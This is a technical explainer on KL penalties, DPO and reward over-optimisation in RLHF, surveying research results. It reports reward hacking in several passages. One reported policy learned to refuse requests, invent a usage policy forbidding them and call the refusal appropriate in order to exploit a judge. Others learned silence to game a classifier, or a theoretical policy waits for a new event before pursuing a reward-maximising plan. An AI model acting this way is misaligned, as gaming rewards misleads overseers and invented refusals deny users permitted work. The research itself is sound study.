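A good estimate of the KL can still produce a bad penalty, because training needs the gradient of the estimate's average over the policy's answers. Changing the weights alters that average by changing both the estimate for each answer and how often the policy writes each answer.

∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ln π ]

When a program differentiates an estimate in the loss, it treats the sampled answers as fixed and computes only the first term. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this does to each estimator:

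- The gradient of k1 is ∇ln π, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The supposed penalty adds noise and nothing else.
- The gradient of k2 averages to the correct reverse-KL gradient, although k2 itself is biased.
- The gradient of k3 averages to that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The whole effect comes from the term w − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise.

In the three-answer example, the correct gradient of the KL penalty on the logits at the first optimum is −0.45, −0.16 and 0.61. Differentiating k3 instead gives −0.41, 0.04 and 0.37. Each of these values is the policy's probability minus the reference's, which is the same form as the SFT gradient with the reference as its target. The correct penalty therefore raises the middle answer's logit, while the k3 version lowers it.

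Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that developers may have made such choices because they picked the term for how well it estimates a number, even though training uses it only as a loss. Tang and Munos name two widely used open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, among the projects the mistake may affect.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested what difference this makes. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, trying k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss. The reference for each model was its own starting version.

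| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward can be explained using a one-token answer, where the policy receives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. The penalty therefore rewards the policy for increasing the forward KL from the reference.

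Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models. At a β of 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on science for Llama. Part of this advantage may reflect a difference in penalty strength, because the same β does not hold the policy equally close under the two divergences, and lower values of β gave higher scores with both.

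Tang and Munos found no such gap when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001. Differentiating k3 and using the correct gradient gave about the same reward at each level of KL. They think the policy stayed so close to its reference that the direction of KL hardly mattered. In a second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to match a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two began far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, but differentiating k3 made little progress. Differentiating k3 could therefore cause problems in a long run even if it causes none in a short one.

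Putting the penalty in the loss causes another problem, even with k2. Each token affects which tokens follow, and so how far the rest of the answer departs from the reference, but a loss that treats each position separately leaves out this effect. Putting the penalty in the reward includes it, because the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that come after it. In the experiment with distant models, gradients for the whole answer reduced the KL faster than any token-by-token version.

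In large training runs, a slightly older version of the policy often writes the answers, and then w no longer averages 1. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 no longer estimates either KL when the tokens come from any source other than the current policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's KL term lacks the correction factor, which is the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds this factor for a large open model. It reports that the uncorrected term was most inaccurate on tokens that had become far less probable under the policy than under the reference. For these tokens, both w and the gradient are very large.

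The correction covers each token separately. Correcting whole answers would mean multiplying the ratios of all their tokens, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product becomes very noisy for long answers. An imperfect penalty can still be better than none. In their runs with out-of-date answers, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

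No KL estimator is best in every setting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which makes both the value and the gradient correct when the answers are sampled from the current policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with k2 in language models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. With k3 the gradients spiked, and with k1 in the loss the estimated KL fell below zero while the policy drifted freely.

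### Clipping limits each step

PPO and GRPO also contain a second restraint, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. The algorithm collects a batch of answers from the current policy, π_old, and makes several updates on it. For each token it computes the ratio u = π(y_t)/π_old(y_t) and maximises

min( u A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage, which is positive for better-than-expected answers. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer stops gaining from this term once its probability has grown by 20%.

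The next batch comes from the updated policy, which becomes the new π_old, so the clipping limit now applies relative to that policy. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% in each of 20 batches, it reaches 0.38. Each step stays within the limit, and the clipping term doesn't measure the total change. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen reference throughout, so it grows as the steps add up.

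*A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that, with suitable settings, clipping the ratio can be equivalent to limiting k3, an estimate of KL divergence. This result concerns k3 between successive policies, so a run that clips every step but has no penalty towards the supervised model can still drift any distance from that model.

### DPO and where the reference enters its loss

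DPO starts from the same optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so ln Z cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

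L = −ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling from the policy. The loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, with each change measured relative to the answer's probability under the reference model.

In the three-answer example with β at 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the best answer from 0.05 to 0.42, a log-ratio of 2.13, and that of the second-best from 0.25 to 0.29, a log-ratio of 0.13. The log-ratios differ by 2, which is exactly the difference between the two answers' rewards.

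A much worse policy can get the same loss on this pair. Suppose the probability of the best answer falls to 0.025 and that of the second-best to 0.017. Their log-ratios are −0.69 and −2.69, which again differ by 2, but the third answer, with a reward of 0, now has a probability of 0.96. The loss depends only on the difference, so both answers in a pair can become less probable while probability moves to answers outside the data. Comparisons that include the third answer would prevent this, but no real dataset covers every answer a model could write.

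Drift can also come from having few judgments per pair. If people prefer the better answer 88% of the time and the data contain many votes, the DPO loss is lowest at a reward difference of 2. But most datasets record only one vote per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and the policy can push the rejected answer's probability towards zero at any value of β. Penalised RL measures the log-ratio on the policy's own answers and subtracts a penalty as the policy moves, whereas DPO makes no such measurement. Amini and colleagues measured a DPO-trained GPT-2 model at 6.76 nats from its reference, which shows why developers should measure the KL after training.

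*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found that DPO's results were sensitive to β, and that DPO did better than related losses without the KL constraint. A stronger reference model helped only when it was similar to the model being trained. The derivation makes this plausible, since a policy that starts far from its reference has initial log-ratios unrelated to preferences.

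Reference-free methods drop π_ref from the loss, which saves the memory and computing a frozen model needs. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and uses a fixed target margin between them. Averaging removes the advantage long answers can gain from summing over tokens. ORPO, another reference-free method, adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer. In both methods, the supervised model influences the result only as a starting point, and the strength of that influence depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

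Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported that SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which conflicts with the finding that the constraint helps. Both results concern answer quality rather than forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, SimPO was no better than SFT at limiting forgetting.

### Other divergences and their optima

The exponential in the optimum comes from the choice of reverse KL. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, treat it as one member of a family. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the probability ratio over the reference's answers:

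D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ f( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

Reverse KL uses f(t) = t ln t and forward KL uses f(t) = −ln t. If the reference gives every answer some probability and the slope f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f′)⁻¹( (r(x,y) − λ)/β )

where the number λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For forward KL this becomes β π_ref/(λ − r), the policy that Tang and Munos identify as the true target of a k3 loss on single answers. A third choice adds a chi-squared term to reverse KL, f(t) = t ln t + (t − 1)², which penalises large ratios more heavily.

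The table applies all three to the earlier example. The first two rows use a β of 1, and the last uses a β of 1/3 because the combined divergence is three times as steep for small changes.

| Divergence | Optimum from 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | Best answer if its reference probability is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.29, 0.29, 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Forward KL | 0.23, 0.12, 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Reverse KL plus chi-squared | 0.40, 0.39, 0.20 | 0.02 |

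Under forward KL, making the best answer ten times rarer in the reference hardly changes the result. The penalty is averaged over the reference's answers, so a rare answer contributes almost nothing to it, however probable the answer becomes in the policy. Even if the answer's reference probability were exactly zero, the optimal policy would still give it a probability of 0.625. Reverse KL would keep that probability at zero, but not every penalty does. Under any penalty, though, training cannot reveal the reward of an answer the policy never writes.

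The chi-squared term has the opposite effect. For large ratios, an answer's probability can grow by a factor that rises roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially, so the policy stays closer to what the demonstrations made common. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made training more robust to errors in the reward model. They prove that, for any f that meets their conditions, the total shortfall from the optimum grows only logarithmically with the number of training rounds. The choice of f changes the constant in front, but the theorem does not single out a best divergence.

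## How far a policy can move before an imperfect reward misleads it

The formulas for the optimal policy treat the reward as correct, but a learned reward is only an estimate of what people want. In the earlier example, three answers had reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose the reward model is wrong about the last answer, which is really worth 0. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the true standard. The table shows the average of each under the optimal policy.

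| KL coefficient | KL from the reference | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.02 nats | 0.57 | 0.285 |
| 2 | 0.12 nats | 0.81 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.68 nats | 1.55 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 nats | 2.74 | 0.081 |

With a large KL coefficient, the second answer gains some of the probability that the worthless first answer loses, which raises the gold reward. As the coefficient falls, the overrated answer gains most of the probability, and the gold reward drops below its starting value while the proxy reward keeps rising. This later stage is called over-optimisation. In this section, KL and drift are measured from the reference policy, which is the supervised model unless the text names another.

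### Measuring the peak with a gold model

Finding the peak takes far more gold scores than people can supply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a model in place of human judges. This gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then took a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations, and optimised it against one proxy at a time. The gold model scored the results, but they did not use those scores in training.

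They optimised the policy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL and the gold reward starts at zero, the curves are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

RL: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

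Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. The RL curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to zero KL, where its slope approaches infinity.

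Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward reached a higher peak, and did so at a larger KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two rewards. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the gold reward, only half of any increase in the proxy reflects a real improvement. Such noise slows the improvement but never makes the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy may have learned to score longer answers higher, even though extra length stops helping beyond some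 point.

One of their test questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions do not follow the average curve closely, and the best of 30,000 answers to this one scored well again.

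### The KL of best-of-n sampling

The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n sampling is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n u^(n−1), so the KL is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)), which equals ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] is −1/n for the best of n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

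The derivation assumes that no two answers tie, which fails when a few answers hold most of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. This happens with two equally likely answers, because selection can do no more than always return the better one. The formula is therefore an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the corresponding bound for forward KL as n − 1 − ln n, about 992 nats for n = 1,000. Forward KL is so large because selection almost never returns the low-scoring answers that the reference often gives.

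Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in gold reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the results were much more similar, though RL reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL of 10 nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. A policy can also change its wording in ways that add KL without affecting reward.

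### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then repeated the RL runs with several KL coefficients. At any given KL, a run with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than one without, but the same gold reward. A larger coefficient only made a run settle at a lower KL, so the penalty worked like early stopping. This can still help a developer who has no gold model to show where gold reward peaks, but only if the coefficient happens to stop the run near that peak.

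The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each step was active in every run, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training Qwen3 models as proxies. Policies trained against proxies that gave a score directly had gold scores that rose and then fell, as before. A KL penalty again did not improve the results, so the researchers left it out of their main experiments.

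When the proxies reasoned before scoring, the policies kept high gold scores by exploiting the gold model. A Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy can learn to exploit it as it can a proxy. Gao and colleagues had thought their own models were too weak for such strategies and cautioned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

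### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply a quadratic loss and a hinge loss, respectively, to the same difference of log-ratios. They tried seven KL coefficients for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

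As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Weakly constrained runs often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao's RL curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Gao's best-of-n curve, a quadratic in the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the RL curve, so we can't tell from these data which of the two formulas is right.

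Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the weakness of the DPO loss described earlier, which IPO and SLiC share. With all three methods, the loss can stay equally low while probability moves to answers that nobody compared. In a small simulated version of the problem, all three moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The win rate still declined after correcting for answer length. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs during training was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who uses these methods therefore needs a separate evaluation to decide when to stop training.

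### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but saw no neat law for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy learns from M comparisons and may move K nats on average from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its gain in gold reward is then at most

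Δ ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof finds one limit from the KL and another from the data.

1. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality says that a policy K nats away can raise the average of a quantity f to at most K plus the logarithm of the reference's average of exp(f). Setting f to t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
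2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and every other response still has an expected reward of μ. On average, no more than 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. A policy that always picked the best of these would gain at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), by the same kind of argument.

Suppose M is 100,000 comparisons, p is 0.01 and σ is 1. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, so the largest useful KL budget is 7.6 nats. The gain is at most 2.83 with a budget of 4 nats and 3.90 with 7.6 nats. At 20 nats the maximum is still 3.90, although the KL term alone would allow 6.32. With ten times as many comparisons, the maximum gain rises to 4.45 and the largest useful budget to 9.9 nats. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase.

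The rule is more reliable for how fast the useful budget grows than for how large it is. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some policy can achieve a gain of the same form, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). In the example that is only 1.5 nats, so the useful budget could lie anywhere from 1.5 to 7.6. The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. That reward can fall only if the proxy has systematic errors.

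To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak across ten values of M, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

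The peak therefore clearly grows very slowly with the data, but the square root is harder to confirm. When random labelling made about a third of the labels contradict the gold model, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root did, at 95.4% to 95.1%. With exact labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. Reweighting the sampled responses by exp(r/β), as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, gave similar results. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies by RL, and they added comparisons by adding prompts, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. Their fits are also to the height of the peak, so they test the rule for the KL budget only indirectly.

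### When rare errors are very large

These curves apply only if the policy has to move some distance before errors dominate. It would not have to move as far if the proxy reward enormously overrated a few answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, but no more gold reward than the reference.

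Their construction takes all answers with a proxy reward above t, raises their total probability to c/t, and scales down the rest. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about c. If F(t) is the reference's probability of scoring above t, the KL is approximately

(c/t) ln( (c/t) / F(t) )

The table gives the full KL for c = 1.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³ | Light tail, F(t) = e^(−t) |
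|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.944 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 0.999 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can behave like the reference 9,999 times in 10,000 and give the overrated answer once, while its KL divergence from the reference stays almost zero. The divergence stays near 1 nat with the light tail, however extreme the threshold.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence can block this construction. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability over the reference's answers. For the heavy tail in the table, it is about 100 at the lower threshold and 10,000 at the higher one. More generally, the gain in proxy reward cannot exceed the proxy's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound gives no protection if the error is so heavy-tailed that its variance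 is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Scores for random tokens and for text written by Llama 7B-chat mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly and found one with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

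Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so at least one of these conditions must not hold in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the gold reward. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors occur only for mediocre answers. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and selecting for them brings the gold reward back to its starting average.

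The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference, but training might not find them. Bounding the reward rules out such policies. However, where the true stakes are also heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a bound would hide the gains and losses that matter most.

### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

A limit on reverse KL restricts how common any behaviour can become. If the reference shows a harmful behaviour once in a million answers, a policy 1 nat away can show it in at most about 9.5% of answers. At 10 nats the limit is about 76%. The guarantee depends on how likely the behaviour is under the reference, which is only a model of the demonstrators.

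*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why that difference matters. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, but a model imitating them takes it 1% of the time. The forward KL from the demonstrators to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from it, yet the reverse KL from the policy to the demonstrators is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what they never would. Supervised fine-tuning makes the forward KL small, and keeping the penalty term small keeps the policy near the imitator, but neither limits the reverse KL from the policy to the demonstrators.

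The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each explanation, another predicts the same behaviour until some new event occurs, then predicts actions that follow a plan for maximising the reward. If describing the event and the plan takes only a few extra bits, the imitator must give this alternative some weight. The demonstrations provide no evidence against it, because the event has never happened. A policy that waits for the event and then follows the plan therefore has a small KL divergence from the imitator. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the total KL is about 14 nats over the policy's whole lifetime.

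More demonstrations help very slowly. They rule out plans tied to events that have already occurred, but a long-running system keeps encountering new, simple events. The theorem assumes unlimited computing power, so it shows how careful imitation could fail in principle and does not describe an existing language model.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open pretrained model, which also served as the reference. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and a classifier rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An architectural constraint held the KL of the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats. At 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored this silence as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, because once both sides were silent, further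 silence was already probable under the reference model.

Both constraints made the teacher worse, and the weaker one did more harm. An automatic judge preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 10-nat policy in about 85% of comparisons, and to that of the 20-nat policy in about 89%. With a 10-nat budget, a behaviour that originally appeared once in about 22,000 conversations can become common. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a lower KL per token did not make the policy safer.

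Total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, would be a worse constraint than reverse KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the imperfect reward become more probable, even when the reference perfectly copies the demonstrators. Finite reverse KL at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

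One proposed way to get a better reference policy is to use a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is in the set, any policy within the KL limit of this imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrators. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

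### Correcting the reward instead

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the proxy's errors. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, points out that the penalty treats two outputs identically if they have equal probability under the reference. The proxy alone then determines which becomes more common, even if it ranks them wrongly.

The penalty can also limit useful learning. In RLVR, a checker may accept both correct solutions and answers that exploit its flaws. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made these exploits rarer than in the starting model. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A strong penalty preserves the starting model's mix of correct solutions and exploits, which helps only if training would have made that mix worse.

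Several alternatives make the reward more conservative. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty term from the proxy score in best-of-n sampling, so an unusual answer needs a higher proxy score to be selected. A similar approach trains an ensemble of reward models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error, but it cannot detect mistakes that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

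Too much caution about errors in a proxy reward discards what the proxy gets right. Suppose the proxy scores two answers at 1.0 and 0.8, and its errors could total 0.5. Ordinary optimisation always gives the first answer. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward splits its probability evenly between the two, which ignores the ranking. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy under the same possible reward. In this example, their rule gives the answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In their experiments, the worst-case method's gold reward peaked at only 0.79. PPO reached 1.20 and GRPO 1.27, while the regret-based rule did best, with a peak of 1.43.

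*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy greatly changes the score. Its method penalizes the squared size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. This worked better than a KL penalty across the paper's tests, which included a learned reward model, rule-based mathematics rewards and a model acting as judge. However, the theory assumes continuous actions and does not show that the method avoids flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

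Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Under Gao's RL curve, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds β d ln k to the final gold reward. This holds if each new reward model is as good as the last and the rounds' distances add up to d.

Retraining can fail because the policy chooses the data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that a policy trained with its effect on the next reward model in view would maximise

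r(x,y) + ⟨ g, I(x,y) ⟩

where I is the change that one more labelled copy of the answer would make to the reward model's weights, and g is the direction in which those weights raise the policy's average score. An accurate label on an overrated answer tends to lower later scores, so the added term discourages such answers. Standard training leaves this term out. The policy then keeps exploiting the current errors, and retraining on its answers can reinforce them. This was particularly likely in their small experiments when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. A penalty that estimates the missing term prevented the failure in simulations and in training with Llama 3.2 1B, but larger models remain untested.

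Another approach looks for exploits while the policy trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method in which a language model periodically reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while Dynalize allowed longer training and better results. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

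## What the supervised model passes on to the later policy

Demonstrations affect the final policy in two ways. First, they influence which answers are available to reward, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the policy samples, and the policy starts as the supervised model. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to each prompt. If the supervised model answers correctly 1% of the time, about 15% of these groups contain a correct answer. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. Second, the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the supervised model's probabilities throughout training. In the earlier example with three answers, making the best answer ten times less likely under the reference model cut its final probability from 0.42 to 0.07.

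Setting the KL coefficient to zero removes only the second route, so experiments can separate the two. In this section, "drift" means the change from the model at the start of RL to the later policy.

### Supervised scores and the result after RL

At many companies, one team handles supervised fine-tuning, another handles RL, and each tries to raise its own scores. This works if the best supervised model also becomes the best final model. Published advice conflicts on this. The DeepSeek-R1 report calls an initial supervised stage necessary, while the report on Meta's Llama 4 warns that too much supervised fine-tuning can constrain later RL.

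In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on demonstrations of mathematical reasoning and then with GRPO. They set the KL coefficient to zero, so the demonstrations could affect the result only through the weights at the start of RL and the answers those weights produced.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL, averaged over seven math benchmarks. The link was weaker for Qwen3 4B Base. More demonstrations substantially raised its accuracy after SFT but hardly changed its accuracy after RL. With some supervised training, its final accuracy was lower than when RL was applied directly to the base model.

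### Short answers and familiar answers

Kang and colleagues also compared different selections from the same pool of demonstrations. Training on the shortest examples raised Llama's and Mistral's scores faster than training on random ones, but the models trained on random examples performed better after RL. The best final Qwen3 model in the study had trained on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and the 10,000 shortest examples, rather than long examples alone.

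This seems to contradict GRAPE's advice to train on answers to which the model assigns high probability, since short answers tend to resemble what the model would write itself. But GRAPE chooses among several answers to the same prompt, so its selection doesn't change the set of problems. Choosing the shortest examples in a pool also favours easier problems, which may leave the model with little training on the methods it needs for hard ones.

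GRAPE's gains were measured before any RL, and Kang and colleagues did not test GRAPE, so nobody has shown that likely answers make a poor start for RL. But the results do show that a better score after SFT is not enough reason to choose likely answers when RL will follow.

### How often to repeat the demonstrations

The study found that repeating examples in supervised training did not always improve the score after RL. In most experiments, two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. With Mistral NeMo 12B, however, eight passes gave a higher score than two before RL but a lower one afterwards. Qwen3's final accuracy fell with supervised training on the same kind of data. In one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower than models trained on repeated ones before RL, and 5.9%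 higher afterwards.

With a fixed computing budget, making two passes instead of one means training on fewer distinct demonstrations but fitting them better, which helps if a single pass has taught the model too little. Later passes mostly make the model more certain of particular answers. A higher learning rate, which some of the Llama runs also used, has a similar effect. The turning point came at about two passes for Mistral and depends on the starting model, so the study does not support a general rule for or against repetition.

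Kopiczko and colleagues got their best results from dozens of passes over a few hundred long demonstrations. They tested their models straight after SFT, so their advice may suit a model that developers will release at that point, but not one that still has to learn by trying different solutions.

### Better predictors of the final score

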